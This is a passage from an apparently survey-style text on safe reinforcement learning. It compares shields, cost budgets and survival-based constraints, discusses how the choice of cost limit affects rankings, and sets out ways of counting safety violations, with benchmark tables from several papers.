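3. If it takes B, disaster follows with probability 0.1, and the agent reaches the next step with probability 0.9. The left-hand condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × $q'$ ≤ 0.1, so the new allowance $q'$ has to be 0.
4. With an allowance of 0, the agent cannot take B again.

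If the agent starts with an allowance of 0.19, taking B would leave 0.1, which is enough to take B again. The agent can also randomise. If it starts with 0.05, it may take B with probability one half at one step and A otherwise.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the state and the allowance stays within the bound over the whole episode, both during and after training. They also prove that, if the risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the bound. The safety guarantee holds only if the shield never underestimates $V$. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so they use a variant that also calculates an upper bound.

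On the grid with the pit, this shield would hold both agents to the same requirement, because a bound of 0.05 on the probability of a fall is equivalent to a limit of 0.05 on the average number of falls. The shielded agent could then mix the two routes as the constrained agent does, which would raise its return from 3.32 to 3.96. Some of the reward that a shielded agent appears to give up for safety may therefore be lost because its requirement is stricter.

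The allowance also helps with the two-room example, where an agent may take a fatal action in one room but not both. The agent has to divide its allowance between the rooms before the coin toss, so the shield no longer depends on a guess about what the agent would have done in the other room.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a media-streaming task, four gridworlds and a version of Pac-Man, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.05. They compared a shielded agent with a plain agent, both trained with the standard algorithm PPO, and with two constrained agents, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The shielded agent stayed within the bound throughout training on every task. It learned slightly more slowly than the plain agent on most tasks, and much more slowly on two where it had to find a way around or across lava while the plain agent walked into danger. The constrained agents seemed to learn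 the safety constraint but failed to reach a high reward on every task. Constrained agents limit average cost, so their requirement was the same as the shield's only to the extent that an episode could contain no more than one unsafe step.

The method requires the agent to learn in a larger space of states and actions, which may slow learning, and requires the designer to know which parts of the task affect safety. In Pac-Man, those parts alone had over 100,000 states. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar allowance without a model, by training a neural network to estimate the risk. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic tasks. In a task with chance outcomes, the agent would also have to learn how to divide the allowance among the possible next states.

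### A cost budget for every episode

An every-episode limit also requires the agent to keep track of the damage it has done so far in the episode. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, illustrate this with a problem that has only two actions. Moving left earns 1 point and does 1 unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If damage may not exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy is to move left five times and then right, which earns 5 points and does 5 units of damage.

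Castellano and colleagues consider a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 at every step, which is optimal when average damage is limited to 5 units. It also averages 5 points and 5 units of damage, but individual episodes vary widely. The probability of at least $k$ units of damage is $(5/6)^k$. The agent does no damage in 17% of episodes, more than 5 units in 33%, and 20 or more in about 3%.

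Moving left exactly five times would also meet the average limit and earn just as much, but that limit gives the agent no reason to prefer this less variable policy. An agent that sees only its current state also can't follow it, because it can't count to five. Under the every-episode limit, the only safe policy for such an agent is to move right immediately and earn nothing.

Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. They then calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe, assuming the worst possible outcomes and the best later decisions. The agent may take an action only if it has at least that much left. This method works like a shield with an absolute guarantee, except that it allows some damage. It also needs less information than a probabilistic shield, because the calculation depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely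 they are.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result: an every-episode limit is equivalent to a limit at every step that changes as the agent spends its budget. Without discounting, the limit $b_t$ follows the rule

$$b_1=d,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t,$$

and the agent satisfies the every-episode limit exactly when $c_t\le b_t$ at every step. Since a shield also works step by step, it can enforce the budget in this form. The shield has to look ahead, however, because the agent might reach a state in which every action costs more than it has left. The method that Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues propose uses an emergency stop in that situation and starts a new episode. In a comparison, an opponent without an emergency stop would be at a disadvantage.

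Counting can also turn a budget into a probability bound. In the media-streaming task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent fills a buffer at either a fast or a slow rate over 40 steps and should use the fast rate no more than 20 times. They add the number of fast steps to the state and treat every count above 20 as unsafe. The agent may then exceed its budget in at most one episode in 1,000.

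If only the shielded agent can see its remaining budget or allowance, the comparison partly measures the benefit of that information, so the unshielded agent should receive it too.

### When researchers score a method by a different requirement

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide a rare experiment in which the mismatch is deliberate. Their methods are unshielded, and they use yet another requirement, based on survival. In their calculations, an episode continues after each step with probability $e^{-\lambda c_t}$, so an unsafe step may end it. The simulation itself keeps running. The requirement is that the episode survive to a randomly chosen time with at least a given probability. If $G$ is the total cost up to that time, then

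$$\text{survival}=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big],\qquad\text{average cost}=\mathbb{E}[G].$$

The first few units of cost reduce survival a great deal, and later units barely reduce it further. For a simple example, let $G$ be the cost of a whole episode and let λ be 0.1. The steady policy's survival is then $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, and the erratic policy's is 97.5%, although their average costs are equal. If the erratic policy's bad episodes became ten times as costly, its average cost would rise to 250 and its survival would stay the same. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy's survival can remain fixed while its average cost grows without limit.

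The two requirements agree in one special case, when $G$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. Survival is then $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, so limiting the average to $d$ is the same as requiring survival of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. For $d = 25$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum survival is about 29%.

Milosevic and colleagues tested two survival-based methods, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and scored them by the usual average limit of 25. The table gives reward, then cost, after one million steps on four of the tasks. VT-MPO builds on MPO, which is unconstrained, and CPO is a constrained agent designed for an average limit.

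| Task | MPO | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 / 254 | 829 / 1.3 | 2,779 / 0.4 | 1,522 / 20.0 |
| Hopper | 1,643 / 410 | 1,293 / 0.2 | 681 / 3.5 | 1,115 / 18.8 |
| CarButton | 26.0 / 250 | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 | −0.8 / 41.0 |
| PointGoal | 28.0 / 56.5 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 | 8.2 / 32.8 |

VT-MPO stayed within the limit on six of the eight tasks and AS-SAC on five. Both exceeded it on CarButton and PointGoal, where their costs were no lower than those of unconstrained MPO. CPO also exceeded the limit on these two tasks, but by much less, and it earned no reward on CarButton.

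On Ant, by contrast, the survival-based methods incurred hardly any of the permitted cost. VT-MPO got about half as much reward as CPO, which incurred 20 of the 25 permitted units, and staying further below an average limit does not count in a method's favor. But AS-SAC incurred less cost than VT-MPO and got far more reward than CPO, so the choice of safety requirement cannot explain the whole difference. The learning algorithms also differ, and CPO tends to improve slowly in the first million steps.

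Milosevic and colleagues also tried to predict where the two requirements would agree by checking whether an unconstrained agent's costs followed the special exponential form. The costs came close to that form on Ant and HalfCheetah, but not on CarButton. The check was less informative on Hopper, which failed it even though both methods met the limit, and on PointGoal, where too few episodes contained violations to draw a conclusion. AS-SAC brought its average cost on PointGoal down to 23.3 after three million steps. A mismatch between requirements therefore makes a score harder to interpret, but doesn't mean the method will fail.

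### Translating one requirement into another

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by training both agents for the same requirement, if a theorem lets them translate it into a form each agent can use. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) gives such a theorem for training a constrained agent to meet a probability bound $p$. The method subtracts $p/T$ from the cost of every step in an episode of $T$ steps, so an unsafe step costs $1-p/T$ and a safe step costs $-p/T$. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the agent averages at most $p$ unsafe steps per episode, so its probability of being unsafe at any point in an episode is also at most $p$.

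The translation works in only one direction, and it can be much too strict. Suppose a robot that enters a hazard always stays there for 20 steps. To average at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, it can enter a hazard in only 0.25% of episodes, although the probability bound would have allowed 5%. A constrained agent trained this way might earn less reward than a shielded one simply because its requirement is twenty times stricter.

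Discounting creates the opposite problem. Most learning algorithms give later costs less weight, so a violation near the end of an episode hardly counts. Mestres and colleagues show that the guaranteed bound then rises from $p$ to $p\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

Over 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.999$, κ is about 1.7, so a target of 5% guarantees only a bound of 8.6%. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, κ is about 2,300, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original bound but makes the requirement stricter still.

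An exact translation would assign an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first unsafe step in an episode and 0 to later ones. The average cost per episode would then equal the probability of a violation. However, when Mestres and colleagues trained with a single signal for whether the whole episode was safe, learning tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was so sparse. In their robot experiments, they used a smoother version of the step-by-step cost instead.

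Translations for shields are cruder. If a shield keeps the probability of any violation in an episode below 2.5%, and an episode's cost is at most 1,000, the average cost cannot exceed 25. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can bound the probability of a violation in this way, as can some of the shields that Heck and colleagues proposed in 2026. A shield with an ordinary risk threshold can too, if the threshold is no higher than $p/T$ (the bound divided by the number of steps) and every state the agent reaches has an action that meets it. For a bound of 5% over 1,000 steps, the threshold could be at most 0.005%, which might block nearly every action.

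When one requirement can't be translated closely enough into the other, researchers can score every agent under both. For a shielded agent and a constrained agent, they would report the average cost per episode and the share of episodes with any violation. Together these figures distinguish the steady policy from the erratic one, and since both come from the same test episodes, reporting the second adds almost no work. If each agent does better on its own requirement, the choice between them depends on the application. Milosevic and colleagues consider a cumulative budget natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues argue that safety on average does not suit a Mars rover, because a single violation could end the mission.

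## How much does the strictness of the limit matter?

Even when both agents have to meet the same kind of requirement, the strictness of the limit can determine the result of the comparison. An agent that ignores safety may meet a loose limit, and a very tight limit can stop every agent from learning the task.

### Where the limit of 25 comes from

Most work on Safety Gym and its successors allows an average cost of 25 per episode. This limit seems to come from Ray and colleagues' original experiments. It is a convention with no basis in the tasks themselves. Tomilin and colleagues use 25 as the default for all eight CRAX tasks without giving a reason.

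How strict a given cost limit is depends on the task. A CRAX episode lasts 200 steps for the robot arm and 2,000 for the robot that pushes a block. If each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 would let the arm be unsafe 12.5% of the time and the pushing robot 1.25%. The cost of an agent that ignores safety is a better gauge of strictness. At the easiest level, this agent ended with a cost of 1,153 on the humanoid's speed-limit task, 100 on Point Goal and 20 on the low-ceiling task. A limit of 25 therefore requires a 98% cut on the first task, a 75% cut on the second and no cut on the third.

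Other researchers use a limit of 0. For the absolute shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, this means that no violations are tolerated. A constrained agent, however, may have a limit of 0 only because its designers shifted the cost scale. Mestres and colleagues did this by subtracting an allowance from the cost of every step. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, also write their limit as 0, because their agents learn their own cost scale from comparisons between pairs of episodes. Measured in the tasks' true costs, the limits in their main robot experiments range from 5 to 40.

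### What should happen when the limit moves

Let $R^*(d)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with an average cost of at most $d$. It can never fall as $d$ rises, because a policy that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. It also has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each episode and follows either the best policy for a limit of $d-h$ or the best policy for $d+h$. Its average cost is at most $d$, so

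$$R^*(d)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big[R^*(d-h)+R^*(d+h)\big].$$

Loosening a limit therefore gains at most as much reward as tightening it by the same amount loses.

In the grid with the pit, when the limit is below 0.01 falls per episode, the robot can comply only by not trying to cross column B in some episodes. As the limit loosens from 0.01 to 0.10, the best return rises linearly from 3.32 to 4.75. Above 0.10, the best return stays at 4.75 because the short route already meets the limit. The slope between 0.01 and 0.10 equals the constrained agent's λ, about 16, so λ also measures how much reward the agent loses when the limit is slightly tighter.

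Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent on CRAX with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent adapted its cost to each limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its reward much more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it. They tested only one algorithm, but the result follows the pattern that the inequality predicts. A small mismatch between two agents' limits is therefore likely to distort a comparison more when both limits are tight.

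Researchers can also make a task stricter by changing what counts as unsafe while leaving the limit at 25. When Tomilin and colleagues halved the humanoid's speed limit, the Lagrangian agent's reward fell from 2,443 to 844, although its cost stayed between 12 and 15.

### One limit for every task

Li and colleagues set cost limits for six Safety-Gymnasium tasks: 5 for three running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 for every task. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, with three agents that inferred the costs from feedback: their own method, PbCRL, and two earlier ones, PPO-BT and RLSF. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost.

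| Agent | Push, limit 35 | Push, limit 20 | Button, limit 40 | Button, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 / 36.2 | 1.81 / 19.8 | 8.96 / 38.3 | 2.62 / 18.5 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 / 34.9 | 1.77 / 20.7 | 8.73 / 37.5 | 1.78 / 19.1 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 / 41.9 | 1.90 / 28.2 | 9.01 / 50.8 | 1.97 / 25.7 |
| RLSF | 1.07 / 20.1 | 0.73 / 14.4 | −2.01 / 4.3 | −2.73 / 3.4 |

With the uniform limit, returns fell sharply on both tasks. On Push, the gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 3.7 points to 1.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the limit made the methods indistinguishable. That is fair for the returns of the first three agents on Push, but PPO-BT still differs in cost, since it exceeded the limit on both tasks.

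Raising the limit from 5 to 20 on the running tasks roughly quadrupled PPO-Lagrangian's cost but increased its return by only 7% on HalfCheetah, 6% on Humanoid and less than 1% on Walker2d. The limit also affects which agent a reader would pick on Walker2d when counting only agents that meet it. With a limit of 5, PPO-BT and PbCRL both met the limit, and PPO-BT had the higher return (2,807 against 2,659). With a limit of 20, PPO-BT's return was still slightly higher, but its cost exceeded the limit by 0.4, so the reader would pick PbCRL.

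### When a looser limit doesn't help

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, tried a much wider range of limits. Their benchmark has simulated robot hands play the piano, and in this test four hands had to play a piece while keeping their power use within a limit of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 or 144. Two constrained agents, CPO and CUP, trained for five million steps at each limit, with three runs each. The musical score was F1, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed.

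CPO roughly matched the theory, playing worse under the two strict limits than under the two loose ones. CUP's lowest average F1, however, came with the loosest limit. That result must come from the learning process or from chance across three runs, not from the task, because any policy that satisfies a limit of 43.2 also satisfies 144. Both agents also finished above the strictest limit, 4.32, so a ranking at that limit would compare two agents that failed to meet it. These results don't show whether meeting it is impossible or just takes longer training.

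### Permissiveness: how much a shield leaves allowed

Shields have the same problem, but with a risk threshold instead of a cost limit. A shield that blocks every action is safe but useless, so researchers also measure *permissiveness*, or how much of the agent's behaviour the shield leaves unchanged. Heck and colleagues call a shield strongly permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already meets the requirement.

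At a threshold of zero, a shield can be both safe and strongly permissive. It blocks every action that might lead to a violation, and a safe policy never takes such an action. Heck and colleagues use a version of the two-room example to prove that, for any threshold between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which no shield can have both properties.

Designers therefore have to give something up:

- An *optimistic* shield adds up the risk that the agent has taken on the path so far, and steps in only when the total exceeds the allowance. It is strongly permissive but can miss the threshold.
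- A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would do its worst wherever the shield isn't watching. It always meets the threshold, but in the experiments it allowed about as little as a shield with a threshold of zero.
- A *constructed* shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then works through a log of the agent's choices. It adds a choice to the permitted list only if the most reckless agent that could follow the list would still meet the threshold.

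Heck and colleagues applied these and older shields to three agents. The *greedy* agent pursued reward and ignored safety, the *timid* agent had learned from rewards that favour safe choices, and the *random* agent picked actions at random. The table shows results for two of the shields on the smaller drone task. The additive shield allows any choice that adds no more than a fixed margin to the lowest achievable risk. Each cell gives the share of choices allowed over 50 steps, then the risk of a violation.

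| Agent (risk with no shield) | Threshold | Additive shield | Constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (24%) | 1% | 21% / 0.1% | 22% / 1.0% |
| | 5% | 21% / 0.1% | 26% / 5.0% |
| | 20% | 100% / 24% | 66% / 20% |
| Timid (1.4%) | 1% | 73% / 0.2% | 83% / 1.0% |
| | 5% | 73% / 0.2% | 86% / 1.1% |
| | 20% | 100% / 1.4% | 86% / 1.1% |
| Random (96%) | 1% | 84% / 5.2% | 72% / 0% |
| | 5% | 84% / 5.2% | 72% / 0% |
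| | 20% | 84% / 5.2% | 72% / 0% |

At a threshold of 5%, the constructed shield looks better because it allows more of the greedy and timid agents' choices, and the additive shield slightly exceeds the threshold with the random agent. At 20%, the additive shield allows more of the timid and random agents' choices and stays well within the threshold with both, but it allows every choice the greedy agent makes and so exceeds the threshold with that agent. Only the constructed shield is proven to meet the threshold with any agent.

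The greedy rows also show that a shield can respond abruptly to changes in the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% had no effect on the additive shield, but raising it to 20% effectively switched the shield off. An experiment with a single threshold would therefore show either a very strict shield or effectively none.

Permissiveness also depends on the agent. On the larger drone task, a shield with a threshold of zero allowed 16% of the greedy agent's choices and 99% of the timid agent's. Heck and colleagues added the shields to already trained agents and measured risk and permissiveness. Permissiveness is not a substitute for reward, because a shield that blocks many choices may reduce the agent's reward only slightly if the replacement actions work equally well.

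### Ranking agents on reward and safety together

A comparison produces at least two numbers per agent, which can be turned into a ranking in several ways. The least controversial is *Pareto dominance*. Agent A dominates agent B if A is at least as good on both reward and cost and strictly better on at least one. Nobody who prefers more reward and less cost would choose a dominated agent. Agents that no other agent dominates form the *Pareto front*, and dominance alone cannot rank these agents against each other.

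A *weighted score*, $R-wC$, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, where the weight $w$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. Another option, used by Tomilin and colleagues, is to discard every agent over the limit and take the highest reward among the rest.

Their results for the easiest Point Circle task show how much the outcomes of these rules can differ. PPO is the plain agent, and PPOCost is a penalised agent that loses 1 point of reward per unit of cost. CRPO is a constrained agent that tries to increase reward while its cost is within the limit and to reduce cost otherwise. PPOPID is a Lagrangian agent with a more responsive multiplier.

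| Agent | Reward | Cost | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 1 | Cost below 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 127.0 | 45.0 | **104.5** | 82.0 | No |
| CRPO | 114.5 | 24.7 | 102.2 | 89.8 | **Yes, highest reward** |
| PPOCost | 103.8 | 11.9 | 97.9 | **91.9** | Yes |
| PPOPID | 90.5 | 21.8 | 79.6 | 68.7 | Yes |

PPOCost dominates PPOPID, but the other three are on the Pareto front, and each comes first under one of the rules. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. The weights are also less neutral than they look. PPOCost comes first at $w=1$, which gives the score it was trained on. CRPO comes first only for weights between about 0.62 and 0.84. If its reward had been 112 instead of 114.5, it would still have been on the Pareto front but would not have come first at any weight. Changing the units of cost also changes the meaning of $w$.

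Changing the limit, like changing the weight, can change which agent wins. PPOCost would win with a limit of 15, and PPO would win with a limit of 50.

### The CRAX ranking

Tomilin and colleagues applied the limit of 25 to seven safe learning methods and plain PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. An agent won if it had the highest reward among agents with a cost below 25.

| Agent | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Cost below 25 |
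|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost at each update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier more responsively | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |

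P3O won the most tasks but broke the limit on more than a quarter of all tasks. PPO-Lagrangian broke it least often and rarely won. Plain PPO's two wins came on the low-ceiling and stepping tasks, where it met the limit without being trained to. P3O won the hardest version of the spider task with a reward of 0.1, where every other agent under the limit scored 0.0. Counting wins gives this result the same weight as the hardest Push task, which FOCOPS won by 40.8 to 5.9.

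Constrained agents also tend to finish close to the pass mark, because they train towards that same cost of 25. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at 24.9. Rescoring the same results with a pass mark of 27 changes four of the 24 winners. CRPO goes from three wins to five, and its share of tasks under the limit rises from 58% to 88%. A shielded agent often finishes well below its limit, so a strict pass mark would favour it over a constrained agent that finishes within a unit or two of the limit.

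### Trade-off curves and fixed limits

Researchers can avoid relying on one limit by plotting a *trade-off curve*. They train each method at several limits or thresholds and plot its reward against the cost measured in testing. The measured cost matters more than the nominal limit because an agent can exceed its limit. PPO-BT, for example, had a cost of 42 on Push with a limit of 35. Li and colleagues tried to correct this overshoot on Goal by training PPO-BT with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. Its cost fell, but they report that it still gave a worse balance of reward and safety than PbCRL, which is a stronger finding than a comparison at 20 alone.

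If one method's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the choice of limit doesn't affect which method does better. If the curves cross, each method is better over part of the range, and a test at a single limit would show only one of them ahead. Testing three limits can reveal much of this: one just under the plain agent's cost, one near the lowest cost that any agent reaches, and one between them.

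Testing at a single limit is enough when the application sets that limit before anyone sees the results. For example, a motor can overheat beyond a known load, and a regulator may cap exposure to a chemical. Tomilin and colleagues contrast a nuclear reactor, where no error is tolerable, with a self-driving car, where unpredictable pedestrians may make perfect safety impossible. An engineer with a fixed cap does not need to know how much reward an agent could earn by exceeding it.

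## How should safety violations be counted?

Researchers can count unsafe steps, unsafe episodes or only the cost above a limit, and they can count during training or afterwards. These choices can change which of two agents looks safer.

The word "violation" also has two meanings when the cost limit is above zero. It can refer to each unsafe step, such as driving through a hazard, or to exceeding the limit. An agent with a limit of 25 may take 24 unsafe steps in every episode and still meet its safety requirement, so a claim of "no violations" could mean either that the agent took no unsafe steps or that it stayed within its limit.

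### The basic counts

Suppose an agent completes $n$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, of which $U_i$ are unsafe, and has a total cost of $C_i$. The average cost per episode is $\bar C$, and the limit is $d$.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | $\sum_i U_i$ | How serious each step was |
| Share of episodes with a violation | $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1[U_i>0]$ | Whether an episode had one unsafe step or hundreds |
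| Total cost | $\sum_i C_i$ | How long the agent trained |
| Cost rate | $\sum_i C_i\big/\sum_i T_i$ | Whether the cost was steady or came in bursts |
| Cost relative to the limit | $\bar C/d$ | Differences between episodes |
| Average excess | $\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,C_i-d)$ | All cost below the limit |

Before Safety Gym, some researchers compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted every unsafe event during training. Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate over all of training, partly because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also wanted to include cost below the limit, since equal costs usually mean equal risk. If agents are scored by their average excess over the limit, one that never enters a hazard scores the same as one that spends 24 steps in hazards in every episode. This matters for shielded agents,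 which often finish well below the limit.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the cost rate has weaknesses. An agent with a cost of 20 in every episode has the same rate as one that alternates between 0 and 40, although the second exceeds a limit of 25 in half its episodes. A long run can also dilute early accidents. If an agent takes 10,000 unsafe steps in its first million steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 1% after one million steps to 0.1% after ten million, even though the number of unsafe steps hasn't changed.

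### How far over the limit?

Suppose two agents each complete four episodes with a cost limit of 25. Agent A has costs of 75, 50, 25 and 0, and Agent B has costs of 0, 0, 0 and 150.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Average cost divided by the limit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of episodes with any cost | 75% | 25% |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 50% | 25% |
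| Average excess, divided by the limit | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Agent A exceeds the limit by 50 in its first episode and 25 in its second, so its average excess over all four episodes is 18.75, or 0.75 times the limit. Agent B exceeds the limit once, by 125, so its average excess is 31.25, or 1.25 times the limit. Agent B therefore breaks the limit half as often as Agent A but has a larger average excess.

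Subtracting the limit from the average cost gives 12.5, or half the limit, for both agents, because episodes below the limit partly cancel out those above it. To avoid this, researchers have to calculate each episode's excess before averaging, counting episodes below the limit as zero.

Tomilin and colleagues use a measure called cumulative violation, which applies the same idea to a whole training run:

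$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(t_1-t_0)}\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the agent's average episode cost when evaluated after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the agent's excess cost averaged half the limit. If the costs of Agents A and B were averages from four equally long stages of training, their scores would be 0.75 and 1.25. If they were single episodes from one evaluation, both agents would score 0.5. The measure therefore prevents a safe period from cancelling out an unsafe one, but safe episodes can still cancel out unsafe ones within the same evaluation.

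Dividing by the limit puts different tasks on one scale, but it is impossible when the limit is zero. Ray and colleagues instead divided an agent's excess over the limit by plain PPO's excess on the same task, so a score of 1 means the agent went as far over the limit as one that ignores safety. To avoid dividing by zero, they set the smallest allowed denominator to 0.000001. The method works only if plain PPO exceeds the limit. On the easiest version of CRAX's low-ceiling task, plain PPO finished within the limit of 25, so an agent that exceeded the limit by one unit would score one million.

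Real agents can also rank differently depending on whether we measure how often they break their limit or how far they exceed it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported both measures, along with average cost, in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their method adjusts the multiplier λ with a technique from control engineering. They tested two reduced versions of it on a racing car task, and the version that broke the limit more often (65% of the time against 54%) had the smaller average violation (14.0 against 15.2). In a separate test of finished agents on a swimming task, an agent with an average cost of 21.3 broke its limit more often than one with an average cost of 22.4 (38% against 28%).

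### How long does a violation last?

None of these measures distinguishes ten separate unsafe steps from ten in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. If $L_i$ is the length of that run in episode $i$, and $D$ is a batch of episodes that the agent collects together, then

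$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb E_D\Big[\max_{i\in D}\frac{L_i}{T_i}\Big].$$

To calculate the "expected maximum consecutive cost steps", Eckel and colleagues find each episode's longest run of steps that incur a cost, as a share of the episode's length. They then take the highest share in each batch and average over batches. They do this separately for each third of training, and can restrict the average to the worst batches.

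One test task rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Each step inside the zone costs 1, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Two constrained agents, CPO and WCSAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training on the hardest version, but in the last third CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC scored 0.50, which correspond to 10 and 25 consecutive steps inside the zone.

The measure depends on batch size. CPO collected ten episodes at a time and WCSAC one. If one episode in ten contains a long violation, 65% of ten-episode batches will include at least one such episode. This puts CPO at a disadvantage, so its lower score is more convincing than it first appears. In other comparisons, the same effect could make the safer agent look worse.

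A low score also doesn't mean that an agent is safe. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score in the last third, 0.19, because it had learned to drive a short path straight through the forbidden zone. Its final cost was 9 per episode, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the cost curve.

One argument is that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief ones at the edge of the forbidden zone help the agent learn where the boundary lies. This is reasonable for overheating or radiation exposure, but if the unsafe event is a collision, ten separate impacts may do more damage than ten steps of contact after one impact.

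*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures duration over a longer timescale. It divides training into epochs, each ending with a policy update, and calculates the average episode cost in each. *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs, excluding the first 30% of training, in which this average exceeds the limit. *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average falls back to the limit.

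Violation frequency and time to safety work best together. Suppose training lasts 100 epochs, of which the last 70 count. One agent exceeds the limit in every second epoch, and another exceeds it for 35 epochs in a row. Both have a violation frequency of 50%, but their times to safety are 1 and 35. Neither measure records how far the agents went over the limit. An agent that never returns within the limit has no time to safety, so researchers need a rule for including it in the average.

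Leaving out the first 30% of training makes more sense for studying whether an agent stays stable once it has learned the constraint than for comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded one. A shield should help most early in training, and an unshielded agent could exceed the limit in all of the first 30 epochs and still have a violation frequency of zero.

### During training and afterwards

A finished agent can be safe even if it had many accidents while learning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore reports separate cost rates for all of training and for the finished agent. In its experiments, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the cost rate is the share of steps that are unsafe.

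The table shows results for a plain agent and two methods that correct unsafe actions. Recovery RL hands control to a second policy when the estimated risk is too high. Safety Layer replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it predicts is safe. Both work like post-shields, but they learn what is dangerous from experience instead of using a model given in advance, so they can be wrong.

| Task | Agent | Unsafe steps, all of training | Unsafe steps, finished agent |
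|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Plain | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| Balancing a pole | Recovery RL | 16.6% | 0.1% |
| Running under a speed limit | Plain | 62.6% | 95.3% |
| Running under a speed limit | Safety Layer | 8.0% | 12.7% |

On the balancing task, Recovery RL was almost perfectly safe by the end, but its violation rate during training was not far below the plain agent's. On the running task, the plain agent became less safe as it learned, because running faster earned more reward.

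The CRAX results show a similar difference. Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four constrained agents on the easiest version of each task. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of them, P3O, exceeded it by an average of more than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit but barely learned the task.

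Safety violations during training matter less when the agent learns in a simulator, where accidents are harmless. A designer who trains there mainly needs to know how often the finished agent commits violations. If a physical robot learns by trial and error, violations during training matter as well.

Ray and colleagues wanted training figures to cover everything the agent did, including its random exploration. Separate evaluations can miss some of this. For example, a robot might choose one action in ten at random during training but none during evaluation, and most of its accidents might come from those random actions. Cumulative violation in CRAX is based on periodic evaluations, so it measures how safe the policy was at different stages of training and does not count the accidents that happened during training.

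### Violations per step or per episode?

In many tasks a crash ends the episode, so an agent that crashes often goes through more, shorter episodes in the same number of steps. This affects any violation rate calculated per episode.

Suppose two delivery robots each train for 100,000 steps, and every episode ends in either a delivery or a crash. The fast robot's episodes average 100 steps, and half end in a crash. The slow robot's episodes average 500 steps, and 80% end in a crash.

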